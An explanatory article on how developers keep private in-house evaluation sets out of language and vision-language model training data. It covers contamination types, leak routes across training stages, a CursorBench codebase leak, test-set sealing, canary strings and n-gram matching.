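# Keeping in-house evaluation sets out of training data in language and vision model reports

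## In-house evaluation sets and what counts as contamination

Companies that release a language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), usually publish a document about it. A technical report describes the model's architecture, training data, training procedure and test scores. A system card includes some of the same information but devotes more space to safety tests and the risks of deploying the model. Some developers combine the two. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, which makes models that anyone can download, has chapters on pretraining, post-training, evaluation and safety.

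Many of the scores in these documents come from public benchmarks, which are test sets whose questions, and often answers, anyone can download. Some developers also report results on an in-house evaluation set, which they build themselves and keep private. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers, or close copies of either in the training data, and it can affect both public and private sets. A model trained on contaminated data may recall answers instead of working them out, in which case its score overstates what it can do. Most of the published evidence concerns public benchmarks because outsiders cannot search for questions they have never seen.

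### Why developers keep private sets

Keeping test data away from a model used to be simpler. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes how the organizers of early image benchmarks such as ImageNet withheld the test labels and scored entries on a central server. The people who designed the test generally chose the training data too. Now, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out, model developers gather their own training data from the web, often without releasing it, while other people write the tests and often publish them. Any test material published online can therefore end up in a later model's training data.

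In *Thomson*, a report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for writing their own tests. Another is saturation, since small differences between the leading models mean little once they all score near the top of a public test. (OpenAI has retired one well-known public coding test, SWE-bench Verified, discussed later.) The third reason is that public tests miss the work their customers do, such as drafting a document under a real practitioner's constraints. Subject experts curated the more than 11,000 items in the company's 20 internal benchmarks. CursorBench has a similar origin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as the internal suite of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, with ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real sessions in the company's editor. Cursor keeps a public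 leaderboard of the scores.

Microsoft's PhiBench is a well-documented in-house evaluation set for language models. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes it alongside phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The team wrote all the questions itself and checked that they were not in the pretraining data. Some tasks involve debugging or explaining code, and others involve finding the error in a proof. A model judges the answers using detailed grading notes. phi-4 scored 56.2 on PhiBench, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.4.

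Microsoft also used PhiBench while building phi-4 to choose the data mixture and training settings. For example, the model scored 48.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 56.2 after two further rounds of training on pairs of better and worse answers. When the team skipped the first of those rounds, it scored only 53.0. Picking whichever version scores best on a set is not contamination, but it also inflates the score somewhat, even if no item ever enters training. This may be partly why the team also tested phi-4 on mathematics competitions from November 2024, which took place after it had collected all its training data, and looked at the results only after fixing every setting.

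The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes ByteDance's internal vision-language benchmark of more than 100 tasks and 12,000 samples. Saturation was again a motive. The company also needed tests in Chinese, since public ones are mostly in English, and it distrusted the fixed scoring rules of public datasets, which can mark a correct answer wrong or rely on a wrong label. The best model on the internal set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6, while scores on many public tests exceed 80. ByteDance periodically changes the tasks and data sources, and it prefers images that do not come from public web crawls "when feasible". That qualifier suggests that some images are on the open web, where any crawler can find them.

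### What the model trains on, stage by stage

Developers train models in stages, using different kinds of data at each stage. For a vision-language model, they often start with the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers the language model can process. ByteDance trained the encoder of Seed1.5-VL on 2.2 billion unlabeled images, then on 4.8 billion images with text, and finally on 65 million combinations of video, audio and text. This data is mostly pictures and captions, but it could still include the picture from a test item that pairs a picture with a question.

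Pretraining comes next and uses the most text. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For phi-4, this stage used about 10 trillion tokens. Web pages and rewritten web pages made up 30%, code 20%, and acquired sources such as books and academic papers 10%. The remaining 40% was synthetic text, generated by other models. For a vision-language model, the developer adds images and video. Seed1.5-VL's 3 trillion tokens, for example, include screenshots and captioned pictures.

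Mid-training is shorter and more selective. Microsoft used 250 billion tokens, with extra weight on long documents, to raise the length of text phi-4 could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000. Reflection used mid-training to strengthen skills such as competitive programming and software engineering. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, concentrated its search for test items on mid-training data because earlier studies suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

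Supervised fine-tuning follows, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample prompts. phi-4 was trained on about 8 billion tokens of these. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences or, for a mathematics problem with a known solution, from a program that checks the answer. The paired answers in phi-4's training serve a similar purpose by a simpler method. Data at these late stages often have the same form as a test, a question with a right answer, so a stray test item would not stand out. An item can also move from one stage to another. ByteDance collected correct answers from its reinforcement-learning model and used them in the next round of fine-tuning, and it did this four times.

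### Types of contamination

An in-house set might contain a photograph of a fruit stall's price board, with plums at €2.60 a kilo and melons at €2.50 each, and the question, "Anna buys two kilos of plums and one melon. How much change does she get from a ten-euro note?" The answer is €2.30. Contamination can involve different parts of this item, and each part can appear unchanged or altered.

| Type | What the training data contain |
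|---|---|
| Question only | The text about Anna, without picture or answer |
| Question with answer | The same text, followed by "€2.30" |
| Image only | The photograph, say on the stall's own web page |
| Image with its question | The photograph and the text about Anna together, with or without the answer |
| Verbatim copy | Any of these parts, exactly as in the test |
| Near-duplicate | The question with four answer options added, or the photograph cropped |
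| Paraphrase or translation | "What is left of €10 after a melon and two kilos of plums?", or the question in German |

Leaking the question alone does little harm here, because the prices are in the picture. Leaking a text-only question can do more harm, because a data pipeline may add the missing answer. Abdin and colleagues collected tens of millions of problems from websites and other sources. Where a problem lacked an accurate solution, they generated answers with a model and kept the most common one. They did, however, search everything they had collected for test items.

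If the question and answer are in its training data, the model can produce "€2.30" from memory without looking at the photograph, so the test no longer measures whether it can read prices. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which proposes a benchmark that changes over time, points out more generally that leakage of either the text or the image can raise a vision-language score.

An image on its own is the hardest case to judge. A training caption like "fresh fruit" would not help the model work out Anna's change, but one listing the prices would give it part of the solution. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, flagged training images that closely matched images in 66 public benchmarks but left them in the released dataset, reasoning that a match does not definitively show that a sample is contaminated. Image overlap can also be mistaken for contamination of both image and text. *Measuring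 Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of medical tests, first recorded joint contamination for one model, Qwen2.5-VL, then downgraded it to image overlap after the text evidence failed a further check.

A model trained on an image and a question together can learn the pair as a unit. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of a road photograph with the question "What is the speed limit on this road?" A model that has memorized the pair is likely to give the old answer even after someone edits the number on the sign.

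How much a copy differs from the original mainly affects how hard it is to find. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, draws the same distinctions and describes using different tools to find exact duplicates, partial matches and paraphrases. Software that compares strings of words catches verbatim copies and many near-duplicates, but it tends to miss the German version of Anna's purchase. Abdin and colleagues concede that their own matching does not reliably catch rephrased items.

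Contamination has no sharp boundary when training examples only loosely resemble the test item. A problem about a different stall with different prices is ordinary practice material, and a model that learns from it has learned a real skill. A problem in which Ben buys pears instead, at the same prices and in the same quantities, is a doubtful case because the answer is still €2.30. A workable rule is to ask whether remembering the training example would give the model the test answer without doing the task.

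Repetition counts as well. Park and colleagues define the degree of contamination of an item *x* as

deg(*x*) = (number of copies of *x* in the training data) × *n*,

where *n* is the number of passes the model makes over those data. Two copies and three passes give a degree of 6. They assume that a higher degree makes memorization more likely. In the phi-4 mixture, a single stray copy among the web pages would have passed through training about 1.2 times on average, and one in the synthetic data about 13.8 times, because Microsoft repeated the synthetic part far more often. The formula counts exact copies only, so the German translation would add nothing to it.

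### Deduplication and decontamination

Deduplication means finding and removing copies, and developers use the word for two jobs. One is removing repeated pages and passages within a training corpus so that the model learns more from each token. For *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, the developers discarded 53.2% of documents as repeats of the same web address, then 14.9% of the rest as identical or empty. This doesn't remove a test item that occurs only once. If the corpus held forty copies of the fruit-stall question, deduplication would leave one, which would reduce the contamination but not eliminate it.

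Deduplication against a test set compares the training data with the test items and removes every match from the training data, keeping no copy. It is the main part of decontamination, the overall process of finding and removing overlap with test sets. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of training data for these models, checked a corpus against 62 evaluations and removed only 0.19% of its documents. The matches clustered on benchmarks that share image sources with common training sets.

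Developers sometimes use "deduplication" to mean both removing repeated items within training data and removing training data that matches test items. Reflection names both steps in the title "Deduplication and Decontamination", which it gives to one section on pretraining data and another on post-training data. ByteDance uses "deduplication" for both. It removed duplicate images from its web data, and it also mentions a "rigorous data deduplication pipeline" meant to stop the model from overfitting to the internal benchmark. Only that stated purpose suggests that the pipeline compares training data with test items.

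Contamination is also different from looking up answers during the test. A model with a search tool may find a test answer on the web. This can inflate its score too, but the cause is the test conditions, so searching the training data would not reveal it. Developers deal with this by controlling the tools. Chen and colleagues gave models retrieval or other tools only when the benchmark called for them, and then gave every model the same ones.

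Overlap makes a score hard to interpret because ability and recall can produce the same number. Take a set of 1,000 items on which a model would get 60% right unaided. If 100 of them leaked and the model now answers all 100 correctly, it scores 64%. A shift of that size could change a ranking, since phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3, a model five times its size, were only 0.9 points apart on PhiBench. With a private set, the error will probably favor the developer's own model, because its training data are the likeliest place for the items to turn up. Chen and colleagues call an internal benchmark "immune" to contamination because it cannot appear in any external training corpus, but it could still appear in the company's own data. Their report uses the name Diverse Queries for both an internal benchmark and a family of reinforcement-learning tasks. The shared name isn't evidence that items crossed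 over, but it means the company has to keep the two apart in its own records. Zhang and colleagues note that when evaluators send test questions to another company's model, that company may store them and train on them later. Secrecy has also failed in practice, as the CursorBench leak in the next section shows. Microsoft's team wrote the PhiBench questions itself, but rather than rely on secrecy, it included PhiBench among the test sets it decontaminated against.

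## How private test items enter training, and where to check

A developer that keeps a test set off the internet controls only the finished items. The material people wrote them from, such as a textbook exercise, a bug report or a customer's request, often stays where data collectors will find it. Items can also leak through the annotators, graders and engineers who handle them, and through the logs that every test run leaves. A useful search for leaks covers the items, their answers and their source material, and the developer has to repeat it at each stage of training.

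### Inherited models and vision encoders

Private test items can be in a model's training data before a developer does any training, because many teams start from someone else's model. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose it partly by measuring perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, on its internal codebase. A model already trained on that code would have low perplexity, so this test could favor a contaminated candidate. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 was trained on Cursor's code, but Cursor couldn't search the training data to check, because Moonshot released the model's weights without it.

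The same problem arises inside a single company. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two NVIDIA models, each of which started from an earlier Nemotron model and was then trained on a trillion tokens to imitate a larger one. If a test item was in the earlier model's training data, cleaning the new data does not remove it from the weights. The developer therefore has to keep the training data for every earlier model and search it again whenever it writes a new test.

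Some open releases let other companies search the training data too. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the pretraining data along with the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), so a company that builds on one of them can search for its private items without showing them to anyone. For the later stages, the university released the pipelines that generate the data, but rerunning them may not reproduce every example. Where no data are available, the developer can only test the inherited model before training it further, using methods described in a later section.

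A vision encoder may also have trained on test images. A developer that trains its own encoder should compare the test images with the encoder's data before training starts. If the developer borrows an encoder, the choice of test images matters more. *V-LUMEN* (2026), a paper on a lookup memory for vision-language models, considers where the images in its public benchmarks came from. Blind and low-vision people took the VizWiz-VQA photographs with a phone app. The app does not draw on the three large collections that supplied V-LUMEN's training photographs, so the team decided not to compare individual images. TextVQA shares its pictures with one of the training sources, so the team compared image identifiers and found no validation image in the training data.

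Arguing that test images are absent from the training data because they came from a different source takes little work, but it covers only the collections that the team knows about. A borrowed encoder may have been trained on others, and the same photograph can have different identifiers in two collections, so comparing identifiers can miss a duplicate. The safest images for an in-house evaluation set are photographs that staff take after the encoder's release and never upload.

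### Pretraining

Test writers often adapt a web page or a textbook exercise that a crawler has also collected. In public coding tests, an answer can leak this way even if the test itself does not. As OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, each SWE-bench problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, paired with the code change that resolved it. That change is now part of the project, so anyone who trains on public code is likely to collect it, even after filtering out every benchmark file. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test after finding evidence, in the words of the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, that leading models "could generate gold patches from memory". A private set built from the same projects would have the same weakness.

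If the person who writes a test item records the web address, or the book and page, of its source, the data team can exclude that source before pretraining begins. The team should also search the remaining data for the original passage, since the finished item may share few words with it and a search for the item's text could miss it.

Companies also train on their own repositories, manuals and support tickets. The test set may be in one of those repositories, along with the script that grades it. A canary string, a unique string placed in test files, lets the pipeline drop any document that contains it. This filter misses the bug report or source file that an item was based on, so the data team also needs a list of internal repositories and document folders to exclude by name.

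Synthetic text can multiply a single leak. NVIDIA translated English documents, most of them from the web, into 22 Indian languages, 12 of them in both their native script and the Latin alphabet. One test item in an English document could become as many as 34 versions, none of which an English text search would match. Searching the source documents before generating anything is much easier. NVIDIA also keeps a record of the source with each translation. A developer that finds a contaminated document late can use such a record to delete everything made from it.

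### Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning

Mid-training data can closely resemble the material in a private test. NVIDIA's software-engineering data for Nemotron 3.5 Super, 65.4 billion tokens, combine whole repositories, bug reports with their fixes, commit histories, build logs and records of AI agents at work. A company that writes private coding tests from its own engineers' work draws on the same kinds of records. Commit histories need particular care because a test file deleted from the current version of a repository remains in its history. A single bug fix can appear in the history, the finished file and the build log. The data team should check each repository, including its full history, as it arrives.

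Fine-tuning data often come from product logs, which can contain private test items for two reasons. Staff may write test items from real user requests that are already in the logs, or they may run the test through the ordinary product, which records every prompt and response. Developers can keep the test runs out of training data by tagging the accounts staff use for testing and excluding them before sampling the logs. For items written from user requests, they also have to remove the original conversation.

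Private test items can also enter training through vendors. One contractor may sell a developer both test questions and training examples, and the same annotators may write both. Two vendors can also unknowingly use the same stock of pictures. Supposedly separate datasets can overlap heavily. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), on a Vietnamese image-text model, reports that 401 of the 558 test images in one public dataset were near-duplicates of training images in another. The team kept the scarce training data and dropped the duplicated test images, leaving 157. A developer that buys data can ask vendors to use separate staff for test and training items and to give the origin of each item, and it should compare every delivery with the test set before accepting it.

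Developers can also create the overlap themselves while trying to fix a weakness. The K2-Horizon team evaluated its largest model late in training, looked for remaining gaps and added a final round of fine-tuning to close them. The team says the model was unfamiliar with the formats of some agent software. Handling those formats is a general skill and reasonable to teach. The risk comes when someone pastes failed test items into a prompt and asks another model for more examples like them. The results may paraphrase the test, and paraphrases are much harder to find than copies. It is safer to give the data team a written description of the weakness, such as "misreads prices per kilo", and to keep all generation prompts so they can be searched for test items.

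### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning tasks look so much like test items that a team may build one pool of tasks and set some aside for testing. A random split leaves related tasks on both sides, such as two bugs with the same cause or two questions about one photograph. Splitting by source avoids this. For coding tasks, that would mean keeping each repository, or each engineer's work, entirely on one side. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), on models that read microscope slides of tissue, confirms that no patient, hospital or other tissue source appears in more than one split. It also reduces each question to a signature made of the wording, the sorted answer options and the correct answer, so shuffling the options doesn't change the signature.

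Cursor wants training to match what users do, so it trains Composer 2 in environments that imitate real sessions in its editor as closely as possible. It also draws CursorBench from real sessions, which would make a stray test item hard to spot in the training data. This stage of training never uses the same prompt twice, which limits how well the model could memorize a stray item. But the model makes several attempts at each prompt and is rewarded for success, so even one appearance would let it practice on the test.

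A leak can spread later in training when developers reuse a model's successful answers as fine-tuning data, as ByteDance did with Seed1.5-VL, or when they merge models. The K2-Horizon team, for example, trained five reinforcement-learning models, for search, tool use and three other areas, and then combined their weights into one. A test item in the tasks for any of the five could affect the merged model. Developers should therefore check each task pool before training, and check any model outputs before using them as training data.

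### Why one check before pretraining is not enough

A single check can cover several training stages if all the data exist at the start. *OmniMoE-VL* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained in four stages. The team merged its instruction data from four collections, compared them with the evaluation splits it planned to use, and removed matching records "before the corpus is organized into the four training-stage subsets". It looked for matching file hashes, matching image and sample identifiers, and near-duplicate images. Searching the merged data also turned up test examples that had reappeared under other names or file paths. The benchmarks were public, but a developer could check an in-house set the same way.

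*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), on a small model that runs on phones and similar devices, does not make clear whether the team's image check covered all the training data. The team compared image hashes "for every training and evaluation image" before the first of three stages. The second stage used "benchmark-decontaminated" question data and two other datasets, including FineVision, whose makers had flagged some images but left them in the release. If the check included the second-stage images, it should have caught the flagged ones.

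Large developers rarely have all their training data at the start, so a check for test items at that point cannot cover everything. K2-Horizon's largest model switched to an updated data mixture partway through pretraining, then went through four mid-training stages. Fine-tuning data generated by other models may not exist until months after the first check. If a developer builds on an existing model whose training data it never had, the first check cannot cover that data either.

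Test sets can also change after the training data has been checked. Suppose a company checks its pretraining data in January and finds no matches. In March an engineer writes a test item about a bug that a colleague fixed the previous autumn. The fix may well be in the pretraining data, but in January nobody had a reason to search for it. Each new test item therefore needs to be checked against old data, including data that the model has already trained on. If the model has trained on a match, the developer can't undo the training but can drop the item.

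Published claims about in-house sets, such as those from Microsoft and ByteDance, rarely go into this much detail. It is hard to find a statement that a developer searched the data from every training stage for items from an in-house set.

### The CursorBench case

Cursor built CursorBench because it found public coding tests a poor guide to how useful a model was in its editor. The tasks come from its own engineers' coding sessions. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave the AI agent. Cursor uses a cleaned-up version of that request as the prompt and the engineer's submitted code as the answer. It refreshes the set every two or three months.

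In March 2026 the *Composer 2 Technical Report* described these tasks as "completely avoiding train-set contamination" because they came from real sessions rather than curated public repositories. That reasoning addresses only leaks through public data, but this leak came from the company's own copy of the code.

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, its first model since acquiring Cursor, on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two companies had trained it together on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's product. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed in a footnote that "an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase was accidentally included in training". According to the footnote, this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, but the exact impact was unclear.

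The size of the advantage would depend partly on the date of the snapshot, which Cursor did not give. A snapshot taken after an engineer's fix entered the codebase would contain the answer to the corresponding test item, although nothing would connect it to the prompt. An earlier snapshot would contain only the surrounding code. That could still help, because the prompts are short (the median is 390 characters) and the agent has to work out which files matter. A model trained on the codebase may find them more easily.

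The case also shows that searching for test prompts can miss leaked answers. An engineer's request to an AI agent is not normally part of the code, so a search for CursorBench prompts could have found nothing in the snapshot. A search for the reference answers would have found any that were there, and excluding the whole repository would have kept them out whatever the date.

Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the launch results, removed the snapshot from the data for future models and announced a larger update to the benchmark. Five weeks later, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) listed CursorBench 3.2 scores of 66.7% for Grok 4.5 and 69.9% for Grok 4.6, with no note about the snapshot. Owen's *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (2026) reports that a footnote in Grok 4.6's model card does disclose that Cursor ran the benchmark on a model trained on Cursor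 workflow data.

Removing the snapshot may not have removed its influence. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, the companies used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6, including software engineering examples. Grok 4.5 could have reproduced parts of the codebase in them. The companies filtered out "problematic traces", but they did not say whether these included material related to CursorBench, or whether Grok 4.6 started from weights that had already learned from the snapshot. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a new, larger base model, so Grok 4.7 would not inherit the snapshot through its starting weights if the new base model's training data are clean.

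The benchmark has also changed. Cursor added new long-horizon problems in version 4.0, which was out by November 9, when LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) recorded its scores. This is probably the promised update, but the changelog does not mention the snapshot or whether Cursor retired the older tasks. In version 4.1, Cursor modified some problems and gave agents more time. Neither leaderboard lists Grok 4.5.

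| Model and effort setting | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 | CursorBench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% | not listed | not listed |
| Grok 4.6, high | 69.9% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | not listed | 46.3% | 48.6% |

Grok 4.6 was 2.7 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.2, 1.3 points behind on 4.0 and 0.4 points ahead on 4.1. We would expect Grok 4.6 to do relatively worse on the newer versions if it had inherited some advantage on the older tasks, but the evidence is weak because the new versions test different skills and Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful. Without a Grok 4.5 score on tasks that the snapshot could not have affected, nobody outside the companies can estimate how much the leak helped.

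### Sealing the test set

A developer can prevent many of these problems by freezing the test set before anyone uses it. The developer stores the prompts, answers, images and grading instructions together, gives the collection a version number and a date, and records who wrote each item and from what source. The data team can use this register to see which sources to exclude. The developer can also use it later to work out which items a leaked document could have affected. In Cursor's case, that would mean comparing the date of each fix with the date of the snapshot.

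Version numbers are more useful if they have a fixed meaning. Terminal-Bench, a public test of agents working in a command line, raises the first number when a change to the tasks or the environment requires rerunning every model. It raises the second when only the grading has changed and existing outputs can be regraded, and the third when old scores still hold. Under this rule, CursorBench 4.1 would have been 5.0. A lab could use the same rule for an in-house set and also require a new search of the training data after any change to the items.

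The people who search the training data do not need to read the test. The test team can hash each item, which turns its text into a short code, and hand over only the codes. The same text always gives the same code, and there is no practical way to recover a long text from its code. The data pipeline then hashes the training documents in the same way and reports any that match.

One code for a whole item would miss even a slightly changed copy, so it is better to hash short runs of words. The question about Anna's change at the fruit stall has 19 words and therefore 12 overlapping runs of eight. Replacing "melon" with "pear" changes eight of those runs, but the other four still match. (The next section covers the choice of length.)

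Hashing has two weaknesses. Anyone who guesses a short question can hash the guess and check whether it is on the list, unless the hash uses a secret key held only on the test team's server. Hashes of words also cannot detect paraphrases or translations. Detecting those requires a program that compares meanings using the readable items, so the test team should run it on its own machines and send back only the identifiers of suspicious training documents.

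### Searching again and limiting access

A developer can track its searches in a record with one entry for each pair of data source and test set. With 40 sources and three test sets, the full record has 120 entries. A new source adds three searches, and a new version of one test set requires 40. Any pair without an entry is unchecked. The list of sources has to include task pools for reinforcement learning, model-generated data and as much of the inherited models' training data as is available. A source that changes, such as a product log that grows every day, counts as new each time the developer copies it again for training.

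Few people should be able to open the test files. Engineers who build models can submit them to an evaluation service that returns a score, perhaps broken down by skill, but no test items. Access rules also have to cover other companies' models, which receive the questions whenever a developer tests them for comparison. Using one as a judge can reveal more, because a judge often also receives the reference answer or detailed grading notes. A developer can run the judge on its own machines, or use a service whose contract forbids storing the data or training on it.

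### Keeping a second set unseen

A private test set loses value when a team consults it constantly, even if no item leaks into training. Cursor tracked CursorBench scores during Composer 2's reinforcement learning, much as Microsoft consulted PhiBench while building phi-4. This is a reasonable use of an internal test, but it can inflate the final score.

The usual remedy is a second evaluation set that plays no part in development. The precedent is Tülu 3, a 2024 post-training project from the Allen Institute for AI. The team divided its evaluations, most of them public benchmarks, into a development suite and an unseen suite. It used the first to compare data and methods, and looked at scores on the second only after settling on the final recipe. The two suites covered similar skills with different tests. In mathematics, for example, the development suite had GSM8K and MATH, and the unseen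 suite had a set of problems from DeepMind.

A developer can also divide private items into a development set and an unseen set, provided that it splits them by source and searches the training data for both. If both sets come from one codebase, a leak of that codebase will raise both scores, and comparing them won't reveal the leak. A lower score on the unseen set can mean that the team tuned too closely to the development set, that some development items leaked, or that the unseen items are harder. Running a few models from other companies on both sets helps rule out the last explanation. Once a team has used the unseen set's score to decide what to change in the next model, that set has become a development set, and the team needs a new unseen set.

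### Replacing exposed items

An item is exposed if it appears in training data, if someone has sent it to a service that may store it, or if its answer or source material has entered training, as may have happened at Cursor. The developer should remove exposed items from the scores of every model in the comparison, so that all the models are scored on the same test. It should keep those items in the search list, because a later data source could reintroduce them and make old scores impossible to interpret.

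New items need to come from material that the exposed source could not have contained. For CursorBench, that would mean code written after the snapshot, preferably including some from other repositories, because a model that has learned a codebase will still have an advantage on new tasks in it. Before replacing the old items, the developer can run both sets on a model with no known exposure. If that model scores 60% on the old items and 50% on the new ones, the new items are harder, and a ten-point drop for the exposed model would not indicate a leak.

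## Finding overlap in text

Once a developer has frozen its test set and listed its data sources, it needs a program to compare them. The program can miss a copy, which leaves the score inflated, or flag text that isn't a copy, which wastes training data and the time of whoever checks the matches. Methods that look for identical characters or words need little compute, but they miss anything reworded. Methods that compare meanings can catch rewording, but they need more compute and also flag a lot of text that only resembles a test item. Developers therefore tend to search all the data for identical text and compare meanings only for a short list of possible copies. Nearly all the published settings and counts come from searches for public benchmarks, though the same programs work on an in-house evaluation set.

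### Canary strings

The search that takes the least compute looks only for canary strings, the unique codes that test writers put in their files. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks from 2022, made the practice popular, and later benchmarks have copied or extended its string. Looking for a few fixed strings takes one quick pass over the data, and a match is almost never a coincidence.

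Filtering by canary string fails when the string gets separated from the test items. People who paste a question into a forum post usually omit the canary, as do models that write out a solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes dropping documents that contained either of two common canaries, and sometimes whole collections of associated documents. Anthropic also asks people who run public tests to attach canaries to the models' responses.

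Developers also have to filter on the canary string, and some don't. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output the BIG-bench canary, and concludes that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string also appears in online discussions of evaluation, which weakens this evidence because a model could learn it there without seeing any test items. A Google employee has explained that the company looks for the text of the questions instead, whether or not a canary is present. Others have reported getting the string from Llama 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, even though Anthropic filtered on it.

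A private canary would be better evidence. Nobody discusses it online, so a finished model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a test file or text copied from one.

### Exact matching

Exact matching searches each training document for the whole test item. The program first normalises both texts, usually by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and reducing every gap to a single space. *MiST* (2026), which presents a set of cybersecurity models, normalises text this way so that differences in layout don't hide a match. Even after normalising, "€2.60" and "2,60 euros" remain different strings, as do two ways of typing the same formula. Anthropic says test documents got past its filters because of differences in formatting.

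Exact matching is simple but can find a lot of overlap. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* lists how much of each benchmark was found in the model's post-training data. One source contained, word for word, 83.1% of the items from CTI-VSP, a test of rating the severity of software vulnerabilities.

For multiple-choice tests, Anthropic used exact matching and dropped a document only if it contained at least five question-answer pairs from the tests. This threshold makes sense for a public test with thousands of short questions, because a page with five exact pairs is probably a copy of the test, while one short pair may match by chance. The threshold would be a poor rule for a small private set, since a document could quote four items in full and stay in the training data.

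OpenAI used a looser version for GPT-4 in 2023. It deleted spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character pieces of each test item, and counted a match if any of them appeared in the training data. This can find partial copies, but it can miss edited copies of short items. Without spaces and punctuation, the question about Anna's change at the fruit stall has 73 characters. Every 50-character piece of it includes the word "melon", so the method would miss a copy that changed the melon to a pear.

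### N-gram matching

A program can catch partial copies more reliably by breaking each test item into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n words or tokens, and searching the training documents for any of them. Comparing every item directly with every document would take far too long. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining corpus, reports a search of about 62 million documents. Comparing 10,000 test items directly with that many documents would take about 620 billion comparisons.

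An inverted index lets a program check training data against many test sets in one pass. The program normalises each test item, splits it into n-grams (runs of n words), hashes each n-gram into a short code, and stores the code in a table with the names of the items that contain it. It then hashes each n-gram in the training data and checks whether the code is in the table. A lookup takes about the same time whether the table holds one test set or fifty.

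The main choice in n-gram matching is n, the number of consecutive tokens that must match. An item of L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams, and changing every nth token, which takes L/n changes rounded down, is enough to remove every match. For example, a 60-token question contains 48 n-grams when n is 13. If someone changes the 13th, 26th, 39th and 52nd tokens, no unchanged run is longer than 12 tokens, so the program finds no match.

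| n | N-grams in a 60-token question | Changes that remove every match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 12 |
| 8 | 53 | 7 |
| 13 | 48 | 4 |
| 20 | 41 | 3 |

Changes made without the filter in mind would usually be less well placed, so it would take more of them to break every n-gram. But one change can be enough for a short question. Changing "melon" to "pear" in the question about Anna breaks all seven of its 13-grams, although some of its 8-grams remain. A question with fewer than n words has no n-grams and needs exact matching.

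OpenAI's use of 13-grams for GPT-3 in 2020 made that length a convention. For Llama 2, Meta measured how much of each item matched, with 80% as the threshold for the most contaminated items, and for Llama 3 it used 8-grams. Many teams still use 13-grams. *MiST* describes a 13-gram filter that removes a training sample after a single match. The team ran the filter with the same settings for mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and the later training on pairs of better and worse answers. For tests that consist of conversations, the team indexed each message separately, so a sample that copied only one message would still match.

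A program can save time by checking only some positions. The Allen Institute for AI built a tool called decon for *Olmo 3* that samples n-grams from each document at regular intervals. When an n-gram matches evaluation text, decon expands in both directions and counts how many more match. It removes the document if the count is high enough. The interval limits how short a copy the tool can reliably find. For example, if a program checks a 5-gram at every tenth position, an unchanged copy must be at least 14 tokens long to guarantee a match.

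### Stock phrases

Short n-grams and low thresholds cause the opposite error. If a private reading test opens each item with "Read the following passage and choose the best answer to the question below," that 13-word sentence is a complete 13-gram. Under a one-hit rule, the program would remove every worksheet on the web that uses the same instruction, perhaps thousands, although none contains a test item.

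One remedy is to ignore n-grams that occur often. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) searched about 155 million English web documents for runs of 8 to 13 words from public tests, ignoring any matching run that occurred ten or more times in the corpus. The search still flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02%. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accounted for 23,275 of the matches, compared with 20 for the coding test HumanEval. BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, so many of these documents may simply quote the same articles.

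A rule that ignores n-grams with many occurrences misses the most widely leaked test items, because an item copied onto ten websites looks like a stock phrase. A private set avoids this problem because its owner knows when each item was written, so the test team can search for the item's n-grams in web text from before that date. Any matches are either stock phrases or source material, and a person can read the list to tell which.

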